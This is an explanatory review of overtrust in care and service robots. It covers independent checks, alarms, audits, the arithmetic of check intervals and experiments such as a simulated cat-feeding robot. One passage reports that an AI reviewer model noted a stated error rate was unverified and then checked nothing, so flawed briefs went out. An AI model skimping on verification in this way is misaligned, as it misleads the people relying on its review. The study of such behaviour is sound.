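# Countermeasures against overtrust in assistive and service robots: verification checks, emergency alerts and audits

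## Overtrust in robots and the three countermeasures

Overtrust in a robot means trusting or relying on it more than its abilities or dependability justify. It matters most when the robot helps people who are old, ill or disabled, because a failure that nobody notices can harm them for days.

An invented case shows how overtrust develops. An 82-year-old woman lives alone and takes a blood thinner every morning and evening. A robot in her kitchen drops the tablet from a box into a cup and brings it to her chair, and an app on her son's phone shows "dose given". For the first two weeks, her son phones every evening to ask whether she has had her tablet, and on Sundays he counts the tablets left in the box. The count is always right. By the third month he has stopped asking, and by the fifth he has stopped counting. In the seventh month, the outlet of the box jams and the robot brings her an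 empty cup. She has poor eyesight and does not notice that the cup is empty, and the app still shows "dose given". This is a silent failure, meaning one that leaves no sign where people check.

After four months of correct counts, the son has good reason to think the robot works, but he has also given up his only way of finding out if it stops working. Three countermeasures address this gap: checks that do not depend on the robot's own report, alerts that bring a human in an emergency, and periodic audits of the robot and the people who run it.

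### Trust, reliance and overtrust

An assistive robot helps a person with daily living, care or rehabilitation. Gul, Turner and Fuentes (2025), in *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, list moving about, housekeeping, medicines, eating, grooming and bathing among the activities such robots can support. "Service robot" is a wider term. The standards body ISO (2021) applies it to a robot that performs useful tasks for people or equipment in personal or professional use, and classes industrial robots separately. The term covers delivery, guiding, cleaning and patrol robots. Whether a service robot is personal or professional depends on its use. *Service robots*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, classes a robot that delivers medicines in a hospital as professional and the same platform in a home as personal.

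Robot researchers commonly borrow their definition of trust from work on autopilots, ships and factory controls. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust requires both uncertainty and vulnerability. If the son could watch his mother swallow the tablet, there would be no uncertainty, and if the robot handed out peppermints instead of tablets, she would have little to lose.

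Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour, in this case leaving a task to the robot without checking or stepping in. Lee and See separate the two using a chain borrowed from social psychology: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, so a questionnaire about trust is weak evidence of what people will do. A care worker with eleven residents may distrust a robot but leave it unwatched for lack of time. A daughter who trusts it may still count the tablets because the nurse told her to.

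Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds that level, and distrust falls short of it. Distrust can also do harm, as when some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If a robot goes from one failure in a thousand doses to one in thirty and the son's trust barely changes, its resolution is poor. Functional specificity is the degree to which a person trusts one function more than another. If a robot gives reminders on time every day but has a clumsy gripper, someone whose trust has low functional specificity will trust the gripper because of the reminders.

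In *Overtrusting robots*, Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues quote Wagner, Borenstein and Howard's account of overtrust, in which a person misunderstands the risk of an action because they underestimate the loss a failure would bring, the chance of a failure, or both. The son might know that the outlet jams now and then but think a missed tablet is harmless. Or he might know what a missed blood thinner can do but believe that the outlet never jams. A talk with the pharmacist would correct the first mistake but not the second, for which he would need a record of the robot's failures.

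Other researchers define overtrust by behaviour. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, use the term when a person seems to trust a system beyond its actual capabilities, or at least uses it that way. They concede that habit can produce the same behaviour without any judgement about the machine. Read narrowly, "beyond its capabilities" would also exclude the tablet robot, which was built to hand over tablets, so the definition has to cover dependability too. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. Aroyo and colleagues report that participants at a 2020 workshop struggled to state necessary and sufficient conditions for overtrust, and agreed only that it involves expecting more of a system than its limits allow.

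Complacency and automation bias are different ways of missing a failure. Complacency means no longer watching. Automation bias, as Ullrich and colleagues use the term, is the tendency to defer to a machine when other information contradicts it. The son who stops counting is complacent. If he did count, found four tablets too many and concluded that he must have miscounted because the app showed every dose as given, he would be showing automation bias. People who followed a faulty robot past the exit signs in a staged fire showed the same tendency. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the two through the different errors people made when a decision aid failed for the first time. Wrong advice brings out automation bias, and missing advice brings out complacency.

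The difference affects what a countermeasure can achieve. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Most family carers work under these conditions. A reminder to look may help someone who is distracted, but it does little for someone who sees the surplus tablets and still trusts the app.

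### Checks, alerts and audits

The three countermeasures differ in who sets them off, when, on what information and at what price.

| | Verification check | Emergency alert | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The user, a relative or a carer | The robot, a separate sensor, or a person who needs or sees the need for help | Someone outside the robot's daily use, such as an inspector or a manager from another site |
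| When | At set times, or after chosen tasks | As soon as someone or something detects trouble | Every few months, or after an incident |
| Information the robot does not control | Tablets left in the box, food left on the plate, the user's own account | A pendant button, a bed or door sensor, a cry for help | Pharmacy refills, repair bills, complaints, interviews with users |
| What it costs | Minutes each time, and part of the freedom the robot gave | Equipment, somebody on call, and false alarms | Days of skilled work, and some of the household's privacy |

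In a verification check, a person uses something other than the robot's own report to find out whether the robot did its task. The Sunday count is one example. A check-in is a check repeated at set times or a regular contact with the user, such as a daily phone call. A check's verification cost is the time, effort, money or benefit given up to do it. Whether the check is worth doing depends on how likely a failure is and how serious it would be. A weakness of checks is that the person who must start one often trusts the robot so much that checking seems pointless.

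An emergency alert is a message, from the robot or from a person, that someone needs help now. It requires almost no effort from the family until it sounds, so it suits households where nobody has time to check. But something has to detect the trouble first. The jammed outlet would not trigger an alert, because the robot's software could not detect anything wrong with the delivery. Once an alert goes out, a person has to respond. Escalation means passing the problem from the robot to a person, and then to others if the first doesn't respond. If only one person is on the contact list, getting help depends on that person having a charged phone within reach. False alarms also take up someone's time and may make the next alert seem less urgent to the person who receives it.

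An audit is a periodic, systematic review of a robot's record, or of how its operators supervise it, by someone outside its daily use. It comes too late to catch a single missing dose, but it can reveal patterns that don't show up in any one day, such as a failure rate that has risen slowly over months or a family that has stopped counting doses. An auditor can also use a planted fault, a harmless failure introduced on purpose to see whether people notice it. Operators can plant faults between audits to keep people watching.

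### Why a check must be independent

A check is independent if it does not fail for the same reason as the thing it checks. The son's app is not independent, because it shows "dose given" whenever the robot's arm has finished its movement, whether or not there is a tablet in the cup. A second app, a dashboard at the care agency or a weekly e-mail based on the same signal would add no information.

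Suppose the robot fails to deliver one dose in 500, and a hand count overlooks one missed dose in ten. If the two errors are independent, about one dose in 5,000 goes missing unnoticed. If the count is instead the robot's own tally of completed movements, the figure stays at one in 500.

Many arrangements lie between these extremes. A photograph of the cup from the robot's camera would reveal a jammed outlet, because the camera works independently of the outlet, but no photograph arrives if the robot's computer has crashed. A hand count doesn't depend on the machinery but may rely on the same instructions. If the doctor has doubled the dose and nobody has updated the list, the robot and the son both follow the old list, and his Sunday count finds no error. An independent check can also be inaccurate. A mother with dementia may be wrong when she says she took her tablet, even though her answer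 doesn't depend on the robot.

The University of New Hampshire's *UNH Awarded $2.8 Million to Develop Robots to Care for People*, which announced a five-year federal grant for home robots in dementia care, describes a sensor beside the pill bottle. If the bottle has not moved by the time a dose is due, the sensor alerts the robot, which gives a spoken reminder. If a few attempts fail, the robot alerts a human caregiver elsewhere, who can step in. The sensor works independently of the robot, although a moved bottle does not prove that anyone swallowed a tablet. However, the caregiver's alert depends on the robot. If the robot's battery is flat, the sensor may correctly register the missed dose, but the caregiver will not be alerted. A second message sent directly from the sensor to the caregiver would solve this problem, provided it did not rely on the same home network.

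### A robot in a New Hampshire apartment

The New Hampshire project has since moved into homes, where its robots have simpler tasks than handing out tablets. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes Brian and Brenda Marquis, a couple in Durham who are both 59. Brian has dementia and has lived with a traumatic brain injury since a car crash in 2012. Brenda, who uses a motorized wheelchair, looks after him. Their robot, which they call Robbie, is a Stretch 4, a wheeled machine with a telescoping gripper that the Californian company Hello Robot launched in May 2026 at nearly $30,000. Several times a day it rolls out of the hallway to lead Brian through exercise videos, prompt him to eat lunch and drink water, or remind him about his medicines and evening routine. It also prompts him to wash when he goes into the bathroom.

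A typical Stretch 4 can also fetch a water bottle and hold it out for a person to drink through a straw. But a robotics engineer operated the robot in the drink-fetching demonstration the news agency photographed at the university. Most older people will not have a robot that can do even Robbie's tasks for some time. O'Brien writes that, apart from robotic vacuum cleaners, the closest thing many of them have to a caregiving robot is a speaker with a voice assistant.

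The university and the family share supervision of the robot. *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) describes pilots with five families, each lasting about six months, in which robots run autonomously in the home. Momotaz Begum, the computer scientist who leads the technical work, called the system a research prototype that graduate students maintain. *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care* (Downs), a poster on two of the project's households, lists the lack of round-the-clock technical support as a limitation. Without that support, the family has to notice faults that occur at night. The poster also describes the "dual burden" of a caregiver who ends up caring for the robot as well.

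The University of New Hampshire reported in *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Helping Participants Stay Independent at Home* (2026) that, by September 2026, the system needed no daily maintenance and participants praised its reliability. The university also says the robot ensures people comply with its prompts. The system uses cameras, motion detectors and door sensors, some of them separate from the robot's body, but it interprets all their data itself, so a relative who wanted an independent check would still need to look at the pill box.

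Brenda Marquis used to order groceries online because she was afraid to leave her husband, Brian, alone for long. Now she leaves him with the robot while she shops or plays mahjong. This change in reliance is clear and valuable. Whether she relies on the robot too much depends on how often it fails and what happens to Brian when it does, and O'Brien gives no figures for either.

Her outings also show why a countermeasure's drawbacks should be considered alongside its benefits. A check that required her to come home at noon would take away some of the time out that the robot gave her. The person receiving care can be burdened too. One man in the pilots asked for a daily reminder to wear the right shoes on his walk, then found it intrusive because he already knew how to do this. So the first question about any evidence on checks, alerts and audits is what burdens they impose and on whom.

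The second question is whether the countermeasures change how much people rely on the robot, and in which direction. A family that installs an alert may watch the robot more closely, or may stop watching because they rely on the alert. Answering this question requires observing people over weeks as they use a robot that mostly works, and such evidence is scarce. Gul and colleagues reviewed research from 2013 to 2024 on older adults' trust in socially assistive robots. They found mostly laboratory studies that relied on questionnaires and interviews, and many of these studies used healthy participants with no age-related disability.

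## Theory: how often to check and what an alarm is worth

A carer can check a robot too much or too little, so judging overtrust requires a standard for how much checking is enough. Engineers who schedule inspections of standby generators and factory machines worked out such standards decades ago, and the main results need only simple arithmetic. This section returns to the example of the son and the tablet robot, using invented figures. Harm is measured as the number of minutes the family would give up to avoid it.

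### When a single check pays

A check is worth making when the chance of a failure, multiplied by the loss the check could still prevent, exceeds the effort of checking. Suppose an evening phone call takes the son ten minutes, and a missed dose that nobody catches leads to 1,000 minutes of extra visits, blood tests and worry for the family. The call is worth making if the chance of a missed dose that day is above 1% (10/1,000). At 2%, the ten-minute call prevents an expected loss of 20 minutes. If the robot gives two doses a day and misses one in 500, the chance is 0.4%, and the call prevents an expected loss of only four minutes. The son would do better to skip it.

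A check's value depends only on the loss it can prevent. A call that comes too late for his mother to take the tablet prevents nothing, however often the robot fails. If she sometimes says yes out of habit, so that the call catches only half of the missed doses, its value halves, and it is worth making only if the robot's failure rate is above 2%.

American negligence law has a rule of the same form. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) ruled on a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank after its attendant had been away for 21 hours. According to the study-notes site Casebriefs, the decision requires a boat owner to take a precaution when its burden is less than the probability of a breakaway times the damage the boat would do.

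### How often to check

A jammed outlet stays jammed until somebody finds it, so the son also has to decide how often to check. Let *c* be the cost of one check, *r* the chance per day that the robot fails, *h* the loss for each day a failure goes unnoticed, and *T* the number of days between checks.

Checks every *T* days cost *c*/*T* a day. A failure is about as likely to come early in the interval as late, so on average it lasts half an interval, *T*/2 days, before the next check. That adds an average loss of *rhT*/2 a day:

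daily cost = *c*/*T* + *rhT*/2

Longer intervals shrink the first term and enlarge the second. Multiplied together, the two terms always give *crh*/2, whatever *T* is, and two numbers with a fixed product have their smallest sum when they are equal. Setting *c*/*T* equal to *rhT*/2 gives the best interval:

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rh*))

If a check takes ten minutes, the chance of failure is 1% per day, and each day that a failure goes unnoticed wastes 500 minutes, the best interval between checks is √(20/5), or two days. The son then spends an average of five minutes a day on checks and loses another five to unnoticed failures, for a total of ten.

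| Situation | Days between checks | Checking, minutes a day | Unnoticed failures, minutes a day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The son knows the true failure rate | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| He thinks failures are ten times rarer than they are | 6.3 | 1.6 | 15.8 | 17.4 |
| He thinks failures are ten times more common than they are | 0.6 | 15.8 | 1.6 | 17.4 |
| A check takes 2.5 minutes instead of ten | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
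| Failures really are 100 times rarer | 20.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

*Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Nakagawa's textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, derives the same formula and notes that it has the same form as the classic rule for how often to reorder stock. The chapter also gives an exact equation, which puts the son's best interval at 1.99 days, so he loses nothing by using the approximation.

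Because of the square root, the best interval between checks changes slowly with the failure rate. A robot that fails 100 times less often should still be checked, at intervals ten times longer. Small errors in estimating the failure rate matter little. Misjudging it by a factor of two raises the total loss, including checking time, by 6%, and misjudging it by a factor of four raises it by 25%. At a factor of ten the increase is 74%, but a son who overtrusts the robot this much won't notice it. He sees his checking time fall from 5 minutes a day to 1.6. If he calculated the total loss from his mistaken failure rate, he would get about three minutes a day, when the true figure is above 17. If he stops checking altogether, the loss is 500 minutes for every day after the first failure.

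Scheduled checks may be pointless for failures that reveal themselves. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* covers systems that show symptoms only some time after they fail. If the delay is always the same, checking is worthwhile only when that delay is longer than the best interval between checks. With the son's figures, a jam that stays hidden for a month needs a check every two days, but one that spills tablets on the floor the next morning needs none.

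The averages can't determine how often to check when help must arrive within a fixed time. Suppose someone who has fallen must get help within 12 hours, and the neighbour with the key takes two hours to arrive. The fall could happen just after a check, so the checks must be less than ten hours apart, even if the formula gives a longer interval. That means three checks a day, which take 30 minutes of somebody's time in total, so an alarm starts to look worthwhile.

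A machine that wears out needs more frequent checks as it ages. In one worked example in Nakagawa's chapter, the failure rate rises in proportion to the machine's age. The first check is due after about 206 units of time and the second 102 units later, and by the fourteenth check the gap has shrunk to 47. The son instead dropped his checks as the robot got older.

### Supervisors who sample too little

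Inspection theory developed around machines, but researchers have also studied how often human supervisors should check a process. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, gave a procedure for how long a supervisor should wait between looks, assuming that he resets the controls after each one using the best information he has. To work out the value of a look before taking it, the supervisor considers each reading he might get, what he would do about it and how much better off he would be, then weighs the average gain against the burden of looking. A look that could not change what he does has no value. For example, the son's ten-minute Sunday count is useless, even when accurate, if he would put any surplus tablets down to his own miscounting.

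People do not follow such schedules closely. In an experiment that NASA's technical archive lists as *Supervisory sampling and control*, participants predicted a randomly varying signal and paid for each sample they took. Their behaviour fell short of the optimal strategy in several consistent ways.

One remedy is to let software schedule the checks. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this for people supervising software agents through tasks of many steps, where one early error spoils everything after it. The program weighs the time a check takes against the time needed to find the first error and redo the work from there. In a test with 48 participants and simulated agents, the computed checkpoints cut task time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The program had good figures for the agents'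 errors and speed because these were fixed in advance, whereas a family with a new robot has no such figures.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki define an operator as complacent only if he samples less often than an optimal observer would. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation consultancy, quotes their warning from 2000 that calling operators complacent blames them for missing signals when poor system design may be at fault. For example, if a jam clears itself after 12 hours, a son who checks every two days, exactly as the formula recommends, will miss three jams in four. Missing a failure therefore does not prove complacency. How often people look is better evidence, and it is the behaviour at issue in Ullrich and colleagues' experiment with a pet-feeding robot.

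*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) applied this standard to earlier data from participants who flew a simulator with several tasks, one of them automated. Those with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the optimum, but they became more efficient over time, contrary to the usual account of growing complacency. In this model, the best sampling strategy did not depend on the automation's reliability, whereas reliability is central to the interval formula. Whether someone counts as complacent therefore depends partly on the penalties the modeller assumes.

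### What a clean record proves

The son cannot look up his robot's failure rate. He can only go by a run of days when nothing went wrong, which is weaker evidence of the robot's reliability than it seems.

If the chance of failure is *r* a day, the chance of *n* clean days in a row, meaning days without a failure, is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. After such a run, the 95% upper limit on *r* is the failure rate at which the run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) traces this rule of three to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 30 clean days, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% a day. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean days, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000, or more than eight years.

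Four months of correct Sunday counts cover about 240 doses at two a day. The limit is then about one failure in 80 doses, or one missed tablet every 40 days. That is a good record, but it did not justify the son in treating the chance of failure as zero.

A day counts towards *n* only if somebody checked. Each later "dose given" on the app may have felt like another success, but the son still had evidence from only 240 doses. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) applies the same distinction to 400 simulated users of an AI assistant. They learned the truth about an answer only by verifying it, while unverified use left them with a noisier and more favourable impression. When they could also see others accepting answers unchecked, a score for overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Making other people's checks visible reversed the increase. No real people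 took part, so the result is at most a reason to ask whether the same happens in a care home where each new colleague sees the others leave the robot unchecked.

Even so, a longer record without failures justifies fewer checks. Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating a software agent's success rate by adding each new success or failure to a running count. If the son starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, his first estimate is 50%. After 30 clean days his estimated failure rate is 1 in 32, and the interval formula gives a check every 1.1 days. The interval rises to 2.2 days after 120 clean days and 3.5 days after 300. A record ten times as long therefore justifies an interval about three times as long. Some of the decline in checking seen in experiments may be sensible learning of this kind. It becomes overtrust when the interval grows faster than the record justifies,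 and no finite record justifies giving up checks entirely.

### Why overtrust can feel efficient

Lijo's single-author preprint from October 2026 models a person who checks an AI's draft for an error. Each extra minute of checking is less likely to reveal an error than the one before. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, the person finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten. In Lijo's example, an error found during the check takes ten minutes to repair, while a missed error leads to 600 minutes of lost time later. Checking then saves time on average only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

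Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error. Someone who knows this should check each draft for about 12 minutes and will let an error through in 0.85% of them. Someone who overtrusts the robot and believes the rate is 1% will check for less than a minute and let an error through in 8.5%. The overtrusting person saves about 12 minutes per draft, including time no longer spent on repairs, but causes about 46 minutes of extra trouble later, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Lijo describes such work as faster and worse, but the person doing it notices only that it is faster.

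The opposite mistake, believing that errors are ten times more common than they are, loses only about seven minutes per draft. In the interval formula, the two mistakes cause equal losses. The cases differ because a later check can still catch a missed jam, but not an error in a draft that has already gone out. A missed tablet is more like the draft error, and when failures cannot be undone, it is safer to check too much than too little.

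In Lijo's model, people who judge a machine's error rate correctly miss errors in the same 0.85% of cases whether it errs in 2% of cases or 20%, because they check less as the machine improves. A better machine therefore saves them time but makes the result no safer until it is good enough to need no checks. Making checks easier does improve safety. Cutting the average time to find an error from five minutes to two and a half would halve the share of cases with missed errors. Experiments that vary how easy it is to check can show whether people respond this way.

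Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, reach a similar conclusion about overtrust with a different model. Workers who overestimate an AI's reliability delegate too much to it, which lowers the quality of the work in more situations. Workers who underestimate it avoid some of that harm but lose some of the benefit.

Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. One language model checked financial briefs that another had drafted, each with nine figures. The instructions counted a lookup as three minutes and an error that reached the client as ten hours. In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. The reviewer caught every error when told the true rate, but when told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the time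 values in the instructions, the reviewer saved an average of 21 minutes per brief on lookups and lost 135 minutes to missed errors. Advice to treat the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer wrote that the 3% rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

The direction of the effect matches the theory, but the theory predicts a gradual change in checking. When Lijo varied the true error rate and told the reviewer what it was, the reviewer instead checked either all nine figures or none in 96% of reviews. A model that follows prices in its instructions is also very different from a tired daughter who has to guess them. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026), another study of AI agents, found that checking fell from 83% of tasks to 68% as the agents worked through more of them, while wrong or missing answers fell only from 31% to 29%.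 Experiments with people are needed to find out whether their checking changes in the same way.

### What a second check adds

Two checks that each miss 10% of failures will together miss 1%, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. This holds only if the two are independent.

Suppose the son and a visiting nurse both count the tablets using the same medicine list. In 5% of failures the list itself is wrong, and both miss the problem. Each independently misses 5.3% of the remaining failures, for an overall miss rate of 10% per person. Together they miss 5.3% of all failures, about five times the 1% that two independent checks would miss. Adding a third person with the same list lowers the figure only to 5.0%, so comparing the list with the pharmacy's record would reduce misses more.

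A second check may not be worth the time it takes, even if it is independent of the first. If failures would take up 100 minutes of a family's week without any checks, a first check that catches 90% of them saves 90 minutes. A second, independent check saves another nine, but takes ten. With the shared list, the second check saves fewer than five.

The same reasoning applies when one person repeats a check. Parmigiani's *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* (1996) gives exact schedules for checks that can miss a failure. In the simple formula, if the son overlooks a jam 10% of the time and each check is a fresh chance to spot it, his best interval shortens from 2 days to 1.8 and his daily loss rises from 10 minutes to 11. But if he overlooks the jam because he is counting the wrong box, he will overlook it again next time, so checking more often will not help.

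### What an alarm is worth

An alarm monitors continuously, so it can respond in time when periodic checks would be too slow, but it also sounds when nothing is wrong. Suppose a woman who falls once a year has a fall detector at home. It detects 95% of falls and has a 2% chance of sounding for no reason on any given day. In a year it produces an average of 0.95 real alarms and 7.3 false ones, so only about 11.5% of its alarms (0.95 out of 8.25) are real, though someone who read "95% detection" on the box might expect nearly all of them to be.

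The share of alarms that are real depends as much on how often the woman falls as on the device. If she fell once a month, about 61% of the same detector's alarms would be real. If she seldom falls, most of the alarms her family gets may be false even though the detector is good.

The single-check rule also shows whether to respond to an alarm. When a neighbour needs 30 minutes to go and look, each visit is worthwhile if leaving a fall unattended is worse than losing 30/0.115, or about 260, minutes of the neighbour's time. Hours on the floor are plainly worse than that, so the neighbour should go every time, even though they will find no fall on seven visits in eight. People find this hard to keep up. If the neighbour starts to ignore every second alarm, the share of falls that bring help drops from 95% to about 48%. DiMatteo, Berry and Czarnecki (2020) similarly argue that many false alarms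 are tolerable in systems that detect inattentive drivers, if frequent alerts remain effective.

A more sensitive detector is therefore a doubtful improvement. Raising detection from 95% to 99% would catch one more fall every 25 years. If the new detector also gave a false alarm on 5% of days, the neighbour would get 18 false calls a year instead of seven, and only 5% of alarms would be real. The robot could instead ask the woman whether she is all right before it calls anyone. If her answers cancelled 90% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 5% of the real ones, about 55% of the remaining alarms would be real, and the robot would still call for help after 90% of falls. Whether fewer false alarms would justify the extra missed falls depends on how likely the neighbour is to stop coming.

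Alarms also need to be checked. *Inspection Policies* deals with standby generators, whose failure shows only when someone tests them or when the power goes out. Similarly, a broken pendant button goes unnoticed until someone tests it or needs it. If such pendants fail silently after 1,000 days on average and are replaced as soon as a test finds them dead, a pendant tested every 30 days is dead 1.5% of the time, and one tested once a year is dead about 16% of the time. If the fall detector failed at the same rate and was tested only once a year, its detection rate would drop from 95% to about 80%. The family would have no sign of this, because a working detector is also silent in a year without falls.

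### Where the assumptions break

Real failures cluster after changes such as a software update, a new shape of tablet or a move to another room, and then stop. Suppose somebody refills the robot once every 30 days, and it jams after 30% of refills but at no other time. Its average failure rate is still 1% a day, so the interval formula would still recommend a check every two days, with a total burden of ten minutes a day. One check straight after each refill would find every jam and take an average of a third of a minute a day. Clustering also weakens the rule of three, because three hundred clean days with the old software are little evidence about the first day with the new version, and ten robots that share a fault do not supply ten independent records.

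The failure rate is often unknown, especially in the first weeks, when the family is forming its habits. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (Keller, 1974) gives a minimax schedule for this case, which keeps the worst possible loss as low as possible. It suits a family with a new robot, though the checks will seem excessive if the robot turns out to be reliable. A rough estimate from the manufacturer's service records, if they were released, would often be enough, because moderate errors in the rate add little to the loss.

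The hardest assumption to defend is that one person bears both the burden of checking and the harm from errors. In Lijo's model, an error that slips through often harms someone other than the checker. The flour on the barge that sank belonged to the United States government, and the court's rule made the barge owner count damage to other people as well as to himself. The work of checking can also fall to someone else. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), which deals with software agents, argues that reduced supervision moves verification work elsewhere without removing it, since someone must still set limits beforehand and repair unwanted effects afterwards. With a care robot, this work may fall to a daughter who had no say in buying the robot.

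Suppose the son gives his mother's harm only a tenth of its true weight. The formula then gives an interval of 6.3 days, the same as if he thought failures were ten times rarer than they are. An observer could not distinguish the two cases from his checks alone. Showing him the robot's failure record would correct a mistaken belief about how often it fails, but it would not change how often he checks if he already knows the rate and gives too little weight to his mother's harm.

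## Experiments on how long people keep checking a robot

In the laboratory experiment closest to the example of the son's Sunday counts, Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine spending 28 days on safari while a robot fed their cat at home. They recorded on which days participants gave up the safari to check whether the cat had eaten.

### The cat and the feeding robot

At the start of each simulated day, participants chose between a day safari, with jungle pictures and interesting facts, and a dull video of a car trip to another village. They had to go to the village to find out whether the robot had fed the cat and, if it had not, to make an emergency call to relatives. The cat could survive two and a half days without food. The robot worked every day for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth.

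Participants rated their trust on a scale from 0 to 10 before the trip and at the end of each week.

| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average checks in the week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Trust rose most in the first week, and by the third week people were checking the robot 28% less than in the first. After the robot broke down, trust fell below its starting level. People checked only slightly more, in part because the fourth week's count includes days before the breakdown. By the end, 64 of the 110 cats (58.2%) had died. People who owned a pet in real life lost 51% of their cats and the others lost 63%, a difference that could be due to chance.

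Ullrich and colleagues also varied what people knew about the robot beforehand. Half of the participants watched a video in which it prepared the food properly, and the other half watched it do the job badly. Independently of the video, half read enthusiastic customer reviews and half read disappointed ones. The video had a large effect at first, with average trust before the trip at 6.5 after the good demonstration and 3.5 after the bad one. A week later the gap had shrunk to 0.8 points. The reviews produced an initial gap of only 0.6 points, which disappeared within the week. After the breakdown, people who had read good reviews trusted the robot less than those who had read bad ones.

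Neither the video nor the reviews significantly affected how often people checked or how many cats died, though the effect of the reviews on checking fell just short of significance. After the bad demonstration 52% of the cats died, compared with 64% after the good one. With about 55 people in each group, the data are consistent with anything from 30 percentage points fewer deaths after a bad demonstration to 6 points more. A family that has watched a robot fail in the shop may well check it more often. The study does show that a few days of smooth running erase most of the effect on trust.

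### What a fixed schedule would have caught

To save the cat, participants had to check on the first or second day of the breakdown. In week three, the average participant checked on 2.3 days out of seven, or 33% of days. Someone who checked on random days at that rate would miss both days 45% of the time (0.67 × 0.67). Checking every second day would have saved every cat, because it always covers one of any two consecutive days.

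Part of that improvement comes from checking more often and part from spacing the checks evenly:

| Pattern of checks | Checks a week | Chance of missing both critical days |
|---|---|---|
| Random days, at the week-three rate | 2.3 | 45% |
| Every third day | 2.3 | 33% |
| Random days, at a higher rate | 3.5 | 25% |
| Every second day | 3.5 | 0% |

Checking every second day takes 14 dull trips in four weeks. Participants made 10.7 on average, so this schedule would have taken only about three more days of safari from each person. It works only if people keep to it, which the study did not test because no participant had a schedule.

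More cats died (58%) than would be expected from random checks at the week-three rate (45%). Checking may have fallen further at the start of week four, but people probably also differed in how often they checked. If a third of them had checked every day and the rest never, the average would still have been 2.3 checks a week, but 67% of the cats would have died. A good number of people had probably stopped checking altogether, which can't be seen from the average. A countermeasure has to reach those people, and the average number of checks could rise slightly without any of them checking more.

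The decline in checking was not unreasonable in itself. If participants had updated their estimate of the failure rate after every check, using the same running count as the son, the estimate would have fallen by a factor of about 2.5 between the middle of week one and the middle of week three. That would justify an interval between checks about 1.6 times as long. The actual interval grew by a factor of 1.4, from 2.2 days to 3.0. The problem was that the cat had a two-day deadline, and even in the first week the average participant checked slightly too seldom to be sure of meeting it.

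The evidence justified participants' trust even less than it justified their behaviour. By the end of week three, trust was 7.8 out of 10, but the average participant had seen about eight successful feedings. By the exact form of the rule of three, that record is consistent with a failure rate of up to 31% a day.

Ullrich and colleagues concede that the danger was fictional, and that people might choose differently if a real pet's life depended on it. On average, participants said they had behaved much as they would in reality, but this is weak reassurance because the cat they had lost was imaginary. Their average age was 25.6, and most were students or had an academic background. The safari was a treat, whereas a real carer who skips a check may be using the time to sleep. Since every participant had the same option to check, the study doesn't show whether a reminder, a compulsory check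 or an automatic alert would have saved the cat more often. The researchers also didn't test programming harmless failures into the robot, an idea they raise but call questionable.

A replication with real stakes is hard to find. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) uses the same structure of repeated choices in a setting closer to care. Participants play a hospital worker who counts medicines and decides, for each delivery, whether to let a robot drive itself to the patient's room or to steer it by hand. But that robot succeeds only 75% of the time. It would complete 21 deliveries in a row about once in 420 attempts, so hardly any participants would experience a run of successes like the three weeks without a failure that preceded the cat's death.

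### Following a robot in a staged fire

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people who had just seen a robot perform badly would still follow it during a staged fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Participants could check the robot's directions by looking at an exit sign, whereas checking in the safari scenario meant giving up something pleasant.

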